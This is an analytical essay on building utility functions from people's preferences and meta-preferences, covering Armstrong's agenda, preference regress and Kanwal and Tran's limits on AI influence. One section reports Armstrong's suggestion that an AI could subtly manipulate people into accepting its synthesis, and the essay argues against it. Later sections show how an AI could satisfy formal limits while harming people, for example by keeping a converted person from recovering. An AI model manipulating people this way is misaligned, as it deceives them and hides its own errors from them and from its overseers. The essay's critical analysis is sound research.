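| Preference | Original weight | After meta-preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Rube in the right bin over the wrong bin | 20 | 19 |
| Rube in the right bin over the floor | 12 | 11 |
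| Rube on the floor over the wrong bin | 12 | 11 |
| Blegg in the right bin over the wrong bin | 17 | 18 |
| Blegg in the right bin over the floor | 9 | 10 |
| Blegg on the floor over the wrong bin | 9 | 10 |
| Rube on the floor over the conveyor belt | 2 | 0 |
| Objects not moving further along the belt | 1 | 0 |

The robot prefers the right bin to the floor by 12 and the floor to the wrong bin by 12, which implies a gap of 24 between the two bins. When asked to compare the bins directly, it puts the gap at 20. The synthesis assigns the scores that best fit all three answers. If the floor is worth 0, the right bin x and the wrong bin −x, Armstrong's result follows from choosing x to minimise 20(2x − 20)² + 12(x − 12)² + 12(x − 12)², which gives stronger preferences more weight. The resulting score is about 10.46 for each rube in the right bin. The same method gives 8.60 for bleggs.

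The robot also has two meta-preferences. The first, with a weight of 1, is to care equally about rubes and bleggs. It moves each bin weight by 1 towards its counterpart, which narrows the difference from 3 to 1. Recalculating with the new weights gives about 9.84 for rubes and 9.22 for bleggs. The second, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about bins should matter. It removes both conveyor-belt preferences because their weights, 2 and 1, don't exceed its own.

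Armstrong points out that this may seem surprising, since before the change the robot lost 4.44 points whenever a rube left the room on the belt. But meta-preferences act on the weights of individual preferences, not on the final scores. A mild meta-preference can therefore cancel something with a large effect on the total score, if that effect came from several weak preferences. For example, if someone thinks that small pleasures shouldn't matter much, the AI could remove many of them, and with them most of what made the person's week enjoyable.

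The example shows that the arithmetic can work, but Armstrong wrote the robot's preferences himself. He told the Future of Life Institute that finding such preferences in a real person is the most important part of the project, and it depends mostly on neuroscience and psychology.

### How meta-preferences change the procedure

Some meta-preferences are about the synthesis itself. For example, the robot prefers that answers it gives inconsistently count for less. Similarly, someone who wants to be thin but also wants the cake in front of them might ask the AI to give long-term goals, like being thin, more weight than short-term ones. *Moral as a preference label* argues that designers shouldn't build in extra weight for moral preferences, because most people already have a meta-preference that whatever they label "moral" should count for more, and they differ in how much more.

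Armstrong lets meta-preferences affect only the method for building the utility function. A philosopher can ask for simple preferences to get extra weight, but can't demand that the final utility function be simple. Armstrong also orders meta-preferences so that each can affect only those below it. The AI combines the highest ones first, uses the result to adjust the next level, and continues down to ordinary preferences. Without an order, "I want a simple moral system" could increase its own weight, because it is a simple preference. The order determines only which preferences can adjust which, so a higher preference can still be too weak to change the outcome. Armstrong largely leaves open how to handle preferences that refer to themselves.

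Most people have no opinion about any of this, so Armstrong gives every step a default to ensure that the procedure always produces an answer. He told the Future of Life Institute that the defaults reflect his own views, including his worry about oversimplifying people's values, and that a person's strong meta-preferences will override them. But for someone who has never thought about how to combine preferences, the procedure uses Armstrong's meta-preferences in place of their own. Armstrong acknowledges this in the agenda and says that designers should at least know when they are substituting their own judgment.

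### Judging the result from outside

Preferences can also be used to check the finished utility function. The calculation already provides some protection, since a strong preference against killing everyone will count against any outcome in which everyone dies. But some concerns don't fit inside the calculation. For example, Armstrong mentions an argument that inconsistent preferences do people very little harm. If the argument is sound, the AI can safely copy more of a person's quirks, but adding up the person's preferences can't establish whether it is sound. He suggests that designers write down a few such considerations and check the function against them, or have an AI do so. He thinks a final review before anyone uses the function could be a sensible precaution.

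Armstrong also proposes testing the whole approach by whether small changes in the method could turn a good outcome into a disaster. Suppose someone is torn between maximising total wellbeing and average wellbeing. A powerful AI might build very different worlds depending on whether it weighted the two 45–55 or 55–45. He accepts this difference as long as the person would find both worlds about equally good.

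*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the project but doubts that meta-preferences can do as much as the agenda requires. People often say things about how to reason that would be disastrous if an AI acted on them, so the post's author trusts the AI less with each extra level of meta-reasoning. The post also compares the agenda to early image recognition, in which researchers designed the parts of their programs by hand. Larger models that learned from data eventually did much better.

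When the Future of Life Institute interviewer raised the same comparison, Armstrong replied that image researchers can check a program against the right answers. Nobody has the right utility function for a person, so more data can't show that a method has oversimplified their values. This is a good reason to design some parts by hand. But it also makes the other objection more serious, because nobody will notice when a person's bad advice about reasoning has spoiled the result.

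### Why a utility function?

People don't behave as if they had utility functions. Someone might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, then cherry pie for maple pie, and then want the mousse back. Armstrong expects them to notice that they are going in a circle and stop, but where they stop depends on the order of the offers. He prefers a utility function because it doesn't drift in this way and is easy to transfer between systems or situations. He also expects people to become more consistent as they gain control over their own minds, and cites investment bankers who have trained themselves to maximise expected money within a certain range. Bankers are weak evidence about everybody else, since their job rewards maximising money.

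One commenter agreed that some formal synthesis was necessary but doubted that it should be a utility function. If a designer wants a robot that accepts correction, it is natural to judge how the robot makes decisions. Turning that judgment into scores for states of the world takes several awkward translations, each of which can introduce errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects that utility functions leave out the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can compare them.

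Armstrong answers such doubts by saying that a utility function can represent almost any pattern of preferences. It can even represent an absolute rule, by scoring 1 if the person never breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. But even if a function can represent how a person compares two values, the AI still needs to know what that comparison is. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, Armstrong says that the value of the Mona Lisa in human lives is undefined for people who haven't worked it out. He says most of the answers they might give would still lead to a world with both art and people. This is reassuring when an AI can provide some of each, but it doesn't settle what a firefighter should do with only enough time to save either the painting or a guard.

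### A snapshot of someone who will change

The utility function represents a person's preferences at a particular time, *t*. Armstrong would accept an average over a short period, long enough to limit the influence of passing urges but not so long that it lets in drift and manipulation. He doesn't want to include all of a person's future preferences, because those could be almost anything. With enough pressure, he told the Future of Life Institute, there is a future version of him who is a Nazi, and there are others who are saints. Choosing which of them to listen to requires a standard that has to come at least partly from what he values now.

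This carries the same risk of lock-in as initial reward, but if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at time *t*, Armstrong's version has more ways to avoid locking in his conspiratorial preferences. The AI removes preferences that rest on factual errors, which may cause most of the problems with Bob's. It also includes his meta-preferences, and *Conditional meta preferences* points out that many of these are about when to change one's mind. For example, people want to adopt a philosophical position if someone gives them a very convincing argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster.

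However, Armstrong accepts a conditional preference only if a small amount of information can trigger it, because a long and persuasive argument could lead someone to almost any preference. This restriction is meant to exclude manipulation, but it might also exclude the slow influences that the woman would like to change her tastes, such as her sister's arguments or a gripping documentary.

Many people regard moral growth as part of who they are. Armstrong suggests several ways to preserve some of it under a fixed utility function, but he doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

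- People can keep gaining skills and knowledge, and some factual learning resembles moral learning. Someone who wants whatever political system makes humanity flourish could become an anarchist on learning that anarchism does.
- If an AI gives roughly equal weight to everyone's preferences, society might make moral progress without any individual's values changing.
- People can agree to change as part of a bargain. A woman might make her values more anarchist if the Anarchist party moves its values towards hers.

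None of these would satisfy someone who wants to discover that their deepest values were wrong. For that person, Armstrong considers making their values gradually less selfish on a schedule, but says this "feels like a cheat", because they would already know where they would end up. He also considers letting their values change freely within defined limits. The main difficulty is that changing values is inefficient by the standards of the original values, so a system that maximises those values will tend to eliminate the change. The person would have to value the process of moral learning enough to accept a worse result by their present standards. Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that his suggestions don't capture everything he means by moral improvement, and that this leaves "a large hole" in the agenda.

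Armstrong explains his wariness of unlimited growth with a story about himself. He wants to be more compassionate, so he becomes a version of himself who cares about more things and wants to be more compassionate still. Eventually he values insects as much as people, and then rocks as much as people. In the end he gets rid of people because they damage mountains. Each version approves of the next, but the original Armstrong would be horrified by the result. His remedy is to require the original person's approval at every stage. This would stop him before he valued insects as much as people, but it would also stop anyone whose moral growth looked wrong to their original self.

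### When the person rejects the result

Armstrong's other major worry is that people will refuse to accept the finished utility function. If a computer tells people "this is what you really prefer", he expects almost everyone to answer "no", largely because it came from a computer. He calls this reluctance "a perfectly fine meta-preference", but has no way to include it in the utility function, since it amounts to preferring any synthesis except the one the AI used.

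Armstrong suggests that the AI could build a first version of the utility function and refine it with people, which might make them more willing to accept it. He adds that if the designers were confident that the function was fairly safe, they might want the AI to subtly manipulate people's preferences towards it. When a commenter asked why anyone would want that, Armstrong answered that people's preferences are inconsistent, so they will tend to insist on something slightly different from whatever the AI proposes, and the manipulation would offset this. The commenter suggested letting people make the changes they ask for, and warned that they would trust the AI less if they found out that it was manipulating them.

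The commenter's argument is stronger. Most people strongly prefer that their preferences not be changed by secret manipulation, and an accurate synthesis would include this, so the AI would usually have to violate the utility function to manipulate people into accepting it. Elsewhere in the agenda, Armstrong himself relies on people's other preferences to stop the AI from forcibly rewriting them. Manipulation would also destroy useful evidence. If a woman rejects her utility function, the AI may have made a mistake about her, and nobody will discover the mistake if the AI has already nudged her into agreeing.

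### From the agenda to concept extrapolation

When Armstrong published the agenda, he gave it at least a 10 percent chance of leading to safe AI and a 95 percent chance of producing ideas that would help other approaches. He numbered it 0.9 because he wanted criticism before releasing a version 1. By 2022 he was working at a company called Aligned AI on what had seemed to him the hardest part of the problem, which was determining what people want in situations so new that they have no preferences about them. He thought contradictions in people's preferences, changes in those preferences, and manipulation by others were all fairly easy to handle.

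Armstrong calls the new work *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to situations where its usual features no longer go together. In one test he describes to AXRP, an AI learns from pictures that show smiling people with the word "happy" written across the image, and unsmiling people with the word "sad". It then sees a smiling person labelled "sad". The AI should notice that its goal could refer to either the face or the word, and produce both readings. Armstrong thinks producing the right reading is harder than picking it from a list. In this test, though, the researchers already knew there were two readings. In undated slides for the Topos Institute, he extends the idea to morality, noting that honour-based, religious and utilitarian moralities reach many of the same conclusions even though their concepts don't match.

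Meta-preferences still have a role in this work. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked what would stop an AI from deciding that someone's values reverse once the record of Bitcoin transactions reaches a certain length. Every example the AI has seen fits that theory, since the record has never been that long. Referring back to the 2019 agenda, Armstrong answered that people would say no if asked whether they would like their values to flip for such a reason, and that the AI can use this to reject the theory. He left open whether an AI should extend ordinary preferences first and then fit them to the meta-preferences, or start with the meta-preferences.

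Armstrong's favourite example of a successful extrapolation is the path from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. It is a hard case for his method because some of the men who signed the Declaration of Independence in 1776 would have rejected votes for women, and a utility function synthesised from their preferences at the time would have included their reasons. Whether it would also have led to votes for women depends on how strongly they wanted to be consistent about equality, compared with keeping things as they were.

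## Where does the chain of higher-order preferences end?

Armstrong's synthesis combines a person's highest meta-preferences first and works down, so it needs a highest level to start from, and it isn't obvious that there is one. The woman who wishes she cared less about scrolling on her phone might decide that this wish is only snobbery and want to stop having it. She might then suspect that calling it snobbery is an excuse to keep scrolling. Each new attitude is a preference about the one before, and any of them could change how much weight the AI should give to scrolling.

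Philosophers raised the same regress against Frankfurt. Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that someone whose second-order desires conflict seems to need third-order desires to choose between them, and so on without end. Otherwise she is a wanton about her second-order desires, with no preference about which of them prevails. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing herself to a desire. He compared this to checking a sum several times and then settling on an answer, confident that further checks would agree (an example discussed in MIT OpenCourseWare's *frankfurt ii*).

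The philosopher Adrian Piper objects that nobody can simply decide that no questions remain. If a person stops asking because she lacks stamina, the level at which she stopped has no special authority. Other philosophers look at how a desire came about instead of at the higher-order desires about it, an approach that *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) calls procedural. But this approach requires a view about which processes are acceptable, and a person can have preferences about that too.

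### How many levels do people have?

In practice the chain may be short. A driver who flashes his headlights at you wants you to realise that he is telling you to check yours, which involves thoughts about thoughts about thoughts. Sperber (1994), in *Understanding verbal understanding*, argues that full communication requires at least three such levels in the speaker and four in the hearer, though neither has to be conscious of them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that most people can keep track of at most about five or six. Because these figures are about understanding other minds, they are only weak evidence of how many levels of preference someone could follow, and they don't show how many she has.

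An AI could therefore try to copy however many levels a person has and stop there. Charlie Steiner thinks this leads to the absurd conclusion that an AI learning people's values should aim to imitate those people perfectly. In practice, the number of levels the AI finds would also depend partly on how many questions it asks, since questions can create preferences.

### Fixed points and shrinking corrections

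Steiner describes two ways to handle the regress without cutting it off. On the *generator* view, each level produces the one below it. Since the same mind produces every level, the AI can look for a *fixed point*, a model of the person that would approve of itself if the AI asked it how to model her. Ideally, its judgments would also resemble human ones in easy cases.

A bad model can also meet its own standards. For example, someone who trusts whatever feels certain may feel certain that this is a good rule. Armstrong warns in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* that such processes are measured by their own standards, so errors in the setup are likely to make them settle on the wrong result.

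Steiner prefers the *patch* view, which treats higher levels as corrections to the object-level preferences. The corrections should shrink quickly, so that the AI can stop after a few without losing much. The AI can also make them without a complete model of the person. Steiner compares this to asking yourself what you would do if you were a better person. You already have some idea of what improvement looks like, so you can adjust your answer in that direction without simulating years of self-improvement.

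Suppose the woman's preference for scrolling starts with a weight of 6, and her wish to care less about it lowers that weight by 3. The table shows two possible sequences of later corrections.

| Corrections applied | Each is minus one third of the last | Each exactly reverses the last |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 3.78 | 6 |
| Eventually | 3.75 | No settled value |

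In the middle column, the total is 6 − 3 + 1 − 1/3 + …, which equals 6 − 3/(1 + 1/3), or 3.75. Her preference for reading has a weight of 4, which is higher, so the AI helps her read. It could have stopped after three corrections and reached the same decision. In the right-hand column, the weight alternates between 3 and 6 forever, so whether the AI offers her a book or her phone depends on where it stops.

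The two views agree when the corrections shrink. In the middle column, each weight is 5 minus a third of the previous one, and 3.75 is the only number this rule leaves unchanged. In the right-hand column, each weight is 9 minus the previous one, which leaves 4.5 unchanged, although the corrections never reach it. An AI following the generator view could choose 4.5, and scrolling would win. But that compromise would come from the method, since the woman has only ever endorsed 3 or 6.

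Whether the patch view works therefore depends on whether real corrections shrink. Steiner hopes they do, partly by analogy with communication, where each layer of modelling can ignore many of the details below it. He admits that the analogy is imperfect and that meta-preferences, as he currently pictures them, seem to grow more complicated at each level. A designer could force the corrections to shrink by giving each level less influence than the one below. This makes some sense if, as *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* warns, people's advice about how to reason is often terrible. The result would then depend on how much the designer discounts each level, as well as on the woman's preferences.

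### Preferences that refer to themselves

Some preferences apply to themselves, so the chain loops back instead of continuing upwards. "Penalise all simple meta-preferences" is itself a simple meta-preference. Suppose it starts with a weight of 1, and at each step it reduces every simple meta-preference, including itself, from its starting weight by half of its own current weight. Its weight goes from 1 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, and settles at two thirds. If it instead subtracts its full current weight, its weight falls to 0. Nothing then penalises it, so its weight returns to 1 and the cycle repeats.

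Armstrong has several partial answers, including the ordering of meta-preferences in his 2019 agenda. In *resolving human values completely and adequately*, an earlier attempt at a synthesis, he ignores any support or opposition that a value gives to itself. This removes the simplest loops, but two preferences can still refer to each other. For example, a cautious man might want to trust his caution less, but distrust that wish because he is cautious.

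A commenter on the earlier post suggested splitting such preferences into numbered levels, each judging only the level below, and seeing what happens as the number of levels grows. If the weights alternate between odd and even levels, the AI has at least detected a contradiction but still needs a way to resolve it. For outright paradoxes, Armstrong expects help from *logical uncertainty*, the study of how to assign probabilities to logical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted.

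He worries more about the preference "reject any value an AI assigns me", which would also reject every revised utility function. He suggests that people may be objecting to how the AI imposed the result on them rather than to the result itself, in which case no calculation can satisfy them.

### Following meta-preferences downhill

So far the woman has stayed the same while the AI consulted each level of her preferences. But people who act on their meta-preferences change, and their meta-preferences often change with them. Steiner compares this to water running downhill, where each place in the landscape is a set of preferences and the slope represents how someone with those preferences would change.

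The chain of higher-order preferences may end close to where the person started, with someone still human who has some updated preferences and perhaps a little more consistency. Or it may end far away, in a state that many different people would reach and that retains little of any of them. Armstrong's story about becoming ever more compassionate, until he values rocks as much as people, is an example of the second outcome.

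This suggests that an AI should help people reach nearby lakes and be wary of distant destinations. But nearness is a doubtful guide for someone who starts out cruel, since the values at a nearby lake may be cruel too. Relying on nearness also assumes that people change gradually. Steiner points out that reading a textbook could make someone more intelligent and alter her meta-preferences in a way that has little to do with the book's subject. If a single action can carry her to the ocean, it is unclear what counts as nearby.

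Daniel Kokotajlo, in the audience, suggested that a place one jump away might count as close, and so might not be so bad from her point of view. Steiner agreed that jumps needn't undermine the whole account, but said the problem was how to measure distance. Counting jumps seems too generous, because a sufficiently powerful drug could turn a person into almost anyone in one jump.

Steiner suggests describing people by many abstract features, as neural networks do with images. Such a network can turn one face smoothly into another, with a recognisable face at every stage. A sudden change in someone's behaviour might likewise become a smooth path through recognisable people. This could restore a sense of distance, but it wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, since a smooth path can still end at an entirely different person.

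### A model of people who choose their outlook

*A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, an economics paper by Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), models a similar process mathematically. In the model, people choose the *worldview* from which they will judge their experiences. When someone considers a future outcome, she gives a weight λ to her current worldview and 1 − λ to the one she would have by then. A lower λ means a more flexible mindset.

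The woman who watches dating shows could use the model to decide whether to become a documentary lover. Suppose her evenings score as follows under the two worldviews.

| | Dating shows | Documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| **Her current worldview** | 8 | 2 |
| **A documentary lover's worldview** | 3 | 10 |

If she stays as she is, she gets 8. If she changes her worldview and watches documentaries, she values the result at 2λ + 10(1 − λ), or 10 − 8λ. She therefore prefers to change only if λ is below 1/4. With a λ of 1/2, she stays as she is.

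She could also start with a mixture of the two worldviews. Bernheim and colleagues prove that cases like this have a threshold, and that people on either side of it move to opposite extremes. With these scores and a λ of one half, the threshold mixture is about 69 percent her current worldview. In Steiner's terms, the threshold is a ridge between two lakes. A temporary restriction can move someone across it for good. If she knew she would have no dating shows for long enough, she would adopt the documentary lover's worldview now and keep it after the shows came back.

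The result changes if one worldview makes everything more enjoyable. Suppose the documentary lover would score dating shows at 9 instead of 3. With a λ of one half, the woman values becoming a documentary lover at 6, compared with 8 for staying as she is. She becomes one anyway, because she can always gain by adopting a little more of the happier worldview while watching the same shows, and each step changes how she judges the next. Bernheim and colleagues prove that she ends up a documentary lover for any λ below 1, even though she can foresee it.

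They also consider people who can choose their own λ, and so choose how they will make later choices. As long as the woman keeps enough of her old worldview to go on watching dating shows, she makes herself as inflexible as possible. This slows the change but cannot stop it if some flexibility always remains.

Bernheim and colleagues also show that, in their model, people who wrongly expect to keep each new worldview forever can't end up in a cycle. Whenever they switch to a different activity, it scores higher under their new worldview than the old activity did under the old one. This proof requires scores to be comparable between worldviews. It doesn't apply if a documentary lover's 10 can't be compared with a dating-show lover's 8, just as the scores of original and converted Bob can't be compared. The model also assumes that people can adopt any available worldview at will, but most people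 who have tried to enjoy exercise have found that they can't simply choose to.

### When reflection leads to more than one place

Even ideal reflection might not lead to a single endpoint. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the theory that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. He had been inclined to accept it, but doubts that each person has only one idealised version. A person who reads the same books in a different order may reach different values, and knowing all the facts doesn't settle how she should resolve a conflict between her desires.

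Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his idealisation includes reading the book, he ends up an egoist who thinks the book enlightened him; otherwise, he remains an altruist who thinks he avoided brainwashing. Knowing in advance what he would conclude doesn't settle whether he should read it.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right procedure, and finds problems with each.

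- A procedure chosen without consulting the person has to include somebody's value judgments, as Franklin and colleagues argued about calm reflection.
- The person's actual preferences about reflection may conflict, and it isn't clear why they should overrule what she wants at the object level. She might reasonably reject a method of reflection because it would make her give up something she loves.
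- Her idealised preferences can't choose the procedure without circularity, since she would need a procedure to find them. Many procedures would also approve of themselves. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might describe the brainwashing as enlightenment.

Checking the procedure more thoroughly doesn't settle the matter either. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, one can always ask why there weren't a hundred copies, or why they didn't think for a billion years.

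Carlsmith thinks different procedures for idealising a person's values may still agree on a great deal. None of his remotely plausible idealised selves, he thinks, would want to torture cats. Where the idealised selves disagree, he suggests treating them as advisers. Choosing which of them to trust is partly a decision about who to be, and he thinks a person can reject an idealised self even if every procedure leads to it.

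A commenter added that how much someone should defer to reflection depends on how settled their values already are, because a committed altruist could lose values worth fighting for, while someone with few firm convictions has little to lose. Carlsmith found this plausible, but thought that caution about unfamiliar forms of reflection might be reasonable for almost everybody.

If Carlsmith is right, an AI that calculates one endpoint and acts on it has made part of the person's decision for her. The AI could instead act with more confidence where the endpoints agree and let her choose where they differ. She would have to choose using her present preferences, including any that better reflection would have removed, but someone would also have to choose any other starting point.

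## Can wishes about one's own change be written as limits on an AI?

An AI that lets the woman choose where her reflection should lead will still influence her along the way, so its designers need to turn her views about being changed into instructions it can follow. They could have the AI weigh an unwelcome change against everything else she wants, or they could forbid every policy that causes the change and let the AI choose any other. Armstrong's synthesis takes the first approach, and ParetoUD takes the second by letting every possible version of a person veto the AI's influence.

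### A penalty or a prohibition

The choice matters a lot in Bob's case. Leaving him alone scores 10 points a step, while the first conspiracy video scores −100 and each later one scores 100. Suppose an AI maximises his moment-by-moment scores, and its designers subtract 500 points once if it converts him.

| Number of steps | Leave Bob alone | Convert him, no penalty | Convert him, penalty of 500 |
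|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −500 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −400 |
| 7 | 70 | 500 | 0 |
| 8 | 80 | 600 | 100 |
| 20 | 200 | 1,800 | 1,300 |

The penalty protects Bob for up to seven steps. Beyond that, the AI scores higher by converting him, because the penalty applies only once but the AI gains 90 points for every further step. A larger penalty only postpones this. If the penalty were 5,000 points, the AI would score higher by converting him from 58 steps, which is less than two months at one video a day.

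The designers could instead penalize the AI for every step that Bob spends converted. With these scores, any penalty above 90 per step makes conversion a loss, however far ahead the AI plans. But if converted Bob rated his videos at 1,000, a penalty of 91 would no longer deter the AI, so whoever sets the penalty has to guess how much a changed person might enjoy the result.

A prohibition doesn't require that guess. If the AI may not use any policy that converts Bob, it won't convert him over any number of steps, however highly he would have rated the videos. But a ban on all changes to his tastes also blocks changes he would welcome, such as learning to enjoy the jazz his daughter plays. Banning only the unwelcome changes requires using his meta-preferences to identify them.

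Even a well-aimed ban only protects people from changes they don't want. An AI that is allowed to teach Bob to enjoy jazz has no reason to do so unless its objective rewards it. The woman who hopes to like documentaries therefore needs her wish included in the AI's objective as well as in its limits.

A limit also has to allow some risk, because almost any video about politics has a tiny chance of leading someone toward conspiracy theories. A ban on every policy that might convert Bob would stop the AI from showing him the news. The designers would still have to choose a number, such as a maximum chance of 1 in 10,000 per year, and the AI could then use up this allowance wherever it gained the most. Bob could at least understand this number, unlike an exchange rate between two versions of himself.

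### The five limits in Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran presented the most detailed set of such limits at a machine ethics workshop in January 2026. At each step, their model tracks the state of the world, the person's preferences and beliefs, the AI's action, and how the AI presents information or asks for input. The preferences come in layers, from short-term wants, to goals that serve other ends, to the person's sense of identity and abstract values. The AI can't observe preferences or beliefs directly, so it must infer them from what people do and say.

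The AI aims to maximise the person's true well-being over the whole period. Kanwal and Tran take well-being to include both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. Nobody can measure it directly, so the AI works from an estimate. It may choose only policies that respect five limits, which Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences.

| Limit | What it measures | Which policies it allows |
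|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | How much the layers of someone's preferences disagree, added up over all steps | Those that keep the total within a tolerance |
| Reflective endorsement | How dissatisfied the person is with everything that happened, judged by their final preferences | Those that keep dissatisfaction within a tolerance |
| Bounded influence | The gap between the person's average preferences under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy | Those that keep each step's gap below a maximum and the sum of the gaps within a budget |
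| Epistemic integrity | The error in each factual belief that shapes the person's preferences | Those under which no expected error rises from one step to the next |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | How much control the person has over what happens next | No fixed rule, but the AI should favour control more as it becomes less sure what the person wants |

Putting the limits into formulas makes it possible to check whether they do what Kanwal and Tran intend. Several don't, at least as written.

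### How a harmful change can satisfy the limits

One way to measure inner coherence is to count the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite orders. Suppose Alice's appetite ranks a burger first, then salad, then soup, while her concern for her health ranks salad first, then soup, then the burger. The two layers disagree about two of the three pairs. An AI could remove the disagreement by helping her enjoy salad and soup, or by soothing her worries about her health until both layers rank the burger first. Both results are perfectly coherent by this measure, although the second would have horrified her.

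Kanwal and Tran clearly want such conflicts settled in favour of the deeper commitment. In their example, someone works to support a family until the long hours start to harm family life, and should then revise the goal of earning more. But the formula counts only the disagreement that remains, which would fall just as far if the person stopped caring about the family. Designers could forbid the AI to change the deeper layers. That would protect Alice, but it would also preserve the shame of the boy whose family taught him that he shouldn't want to dance.

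The tolerance has a separate problem. Kanwal and Tran describe it as the amount of disagreement the system may cause, but the sum also includes existing disagreement. Suppose the woman's conflict between dating shows and documentaries measures 0.5 every evening, with or without the AI, and the tolerance is 10. Even if the AI leaves her alone, the sum exceeds the tolerance on the twenty-first evening. To stay within it, the AI would have to reduce her inner conflict whether she wanted that or not. Counting only the conflict that the AI adds would fix this.

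Reflective endorsement fails in a more worrying way, because it can forbid Bob's recovery as well as allow his conversion, which he approves of afterwards. Suppose one AI shows him videos for eight steps, while another shows him videos for four steps and then stops. Under the second AI, Bob returns to his original self and wishes he had never seen the four videos. If the tolerance is low, the limit forbids this policy and allows the first, which keeps him converted to the end. An AI that has already changed someone for the worse can therefore satisfy the limit by preventing them from changing back.

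Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could ask for endorsement over a period instead of at a single final moment. That helps only if the period includes moments before the AI's influence begins or after it wears off. If Bob watches videos throughout, he is already converted at each of the last few steps.

### Measuring how far someone has moved

Bounded influence is meant to limit changes that endorsement would allow. It compares the person with a baseline, such as how they would develop if the AI did very little. This helps Bob because the limit applies to lock-in as well as conversion. If he would return to his original self once the videos stopped, keeping him converted counts as influence at every step, even though he would approve of it.

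Kanwal and Tran want to limit both the total amount of change and its speed. To limit speed, they set a maximum for the gap at each step, which they describe as the largest shift allowed in a single step. But the gap is the distance between the person and the baseline at that moment, not how far the person has moved since the previous step.

Suppose a viewer would keep rating documentaries 3 out of 10 without the AI, and the maximum gap is 3. An AI that raises her rating to 6 overnight stays within the limit. An AI that raises it by half a point a month breaks the limit in the seventh month, when she reaches 6.5. A real speed limit would compare each month's gap with the previous month's, and would rule out the overnight change.

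A change uses up more of the budget for total influence the longer the person keeps it, because the AI adds up the gap at every step. If an AI tutor leads a pupil to like maths one point more than she otherwise would for 100 weeks, that uses as much of the budget as a ten-point change that lasts ten weeks. Over a long enough period, any fixed budget rules out every lasting change, including the ones that schools exist to bring about. Bob's one-off penalty had the opposite problem, because a long enough period made it too weak.

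Another problem is that the formula compares the person's *expected* preferences under the two policies, so opposite changes can cancel out. Suppose a news feed is equally likely to push a political moderate five points to the left or five points to the right. Her expected position is 0, the same as without the feed, so the measured influence is zero even though she is certain to end up at one extreme or the other. The remedy is to measure how far she moves in each possible future and then average those distances, which gives 5 here.

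The problems with speed, lasting changes and averages come from how the formulas are written, and each is fairly simple to fix. Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran say it should depend on context. For example, an educational system might be compared with a human tutor instead of with no intervention. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline is a poor guide when someone's preferences are already developing in a harmful direction, such as through addiction, and that an AI may then have to intervene to preserve the person's agency.

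Even "doing nothing" can be ambiguous. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election followed the news less, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. For someone who has used Facebook for years, the baseline could be her life with its present feed or her life without Facebook, and the study suggests she would turn out differently in each. A new recommender that kept her as polarised as she is now would have no influence on her political views compared with the first baseline, but a good deal compared with the second.

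Kanwal and Tran also don't say how to choose the tolerances or the measure of distance. Suppose the distance between the two Bobs is 1, and an AI shows him videos for eight steps. He starts the first step as his original self, so he is converted for the other seven. If the gap at each step may be as large as 1, a total budget of 7 permits this, while any budget below 1 rules out converting him for even one step. Kanwal and Tran describe the choice of tolerances and distance measure as open research questions, which is fair, but we can't yet use the limit on influence to tell whether Bob is safe.

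### Beliefs and options

Epistemic integrity protects Bob more than any of the other limits. It can even distinguish his case from that of Diana, the tired woman with the AI trainer, whose scores are identical to his. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the moon landings were faked, and the videos raise this to 90 percent. His error, measured as the square of the gap between his estimate and the truth, rises from 0.0025 to 0.81, so the limit forbids the videos. Diana's trainer can energise her without telling her anything false, so the limit need not forbid it.

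This works because the model includes information that the scores leave out, but it works only where somebody knows the facts. Kanwal and Tran advise caution where the evidence is thin. They also apply the limit only to factual error, not to moral disagreement. But much influence doesn't depend on false beliefs. A drinks company can make people fond of its product by repeatedly showing it at happy parties, even if viewers know exactly what is in the bottle.

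The formula is also stricter than the principle behind it. Kanwal and Tran say that a system should at least not make such errors worse, but the formula requires that expected error not rise, whatever the cause. If Bob's brother is about to persuade him of a false rumour, an AI that stays out of the conversation breaks the limit. To comply, it would have to argue with the brother or warn Bob about him, which many people would find more intrusive than the rumour.

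Empowerment is the only limit without its own formula, although Kanwal and Tran point to a standard measure called *mutual information*. It measures how much an observer can learn about what will happen from knowing a person's action. Someone who is equally likely to choose any of four doors, each leading to a different room, has two bits of control. If all four doors lead to the same room, she has none. Kanwal and Tran add that an AI should consider more than a person's external options and preserve her ability to revise her beliefs and preferences.

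Keeping people's options open is sensible when an AI doesn't know what they want. But some people want fewer options, like George's dieter, who keeps no biscuits in the house. If the AI is unsure how much he means it, under this principle it would leave biscuits within reach. An AI could also get around the principle by making people more predictable. Someone who has watched nothing but conspiracy videos for a year is easy to predict, so the AI becomes more confident about what they want and has less reason to preserve their alternatives.

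The AI can check all five limits only against its own estimates of someone's preferences and beliefs. When it searches many policies for the highest score, it will tend to find policies that look permissible because those estimates are wrong. A hard limit on an estimate therefore limits what happens to the person less strictly, and designers would need to leave a margin for error.

### Whose meta-preferences are these?

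Kanwal and Tran chose the five limits themselves. They take the term "meta-preference" from Franklin and colleagues but apply it to rules for an AI system. Their model places the person's own views about which motives should govern her in the identity layer, which they connect to Frankfurt's work. The AI estimates these views, along with the person's other preferences, and may alter them within the limits, but the views don't determine what the limits are.

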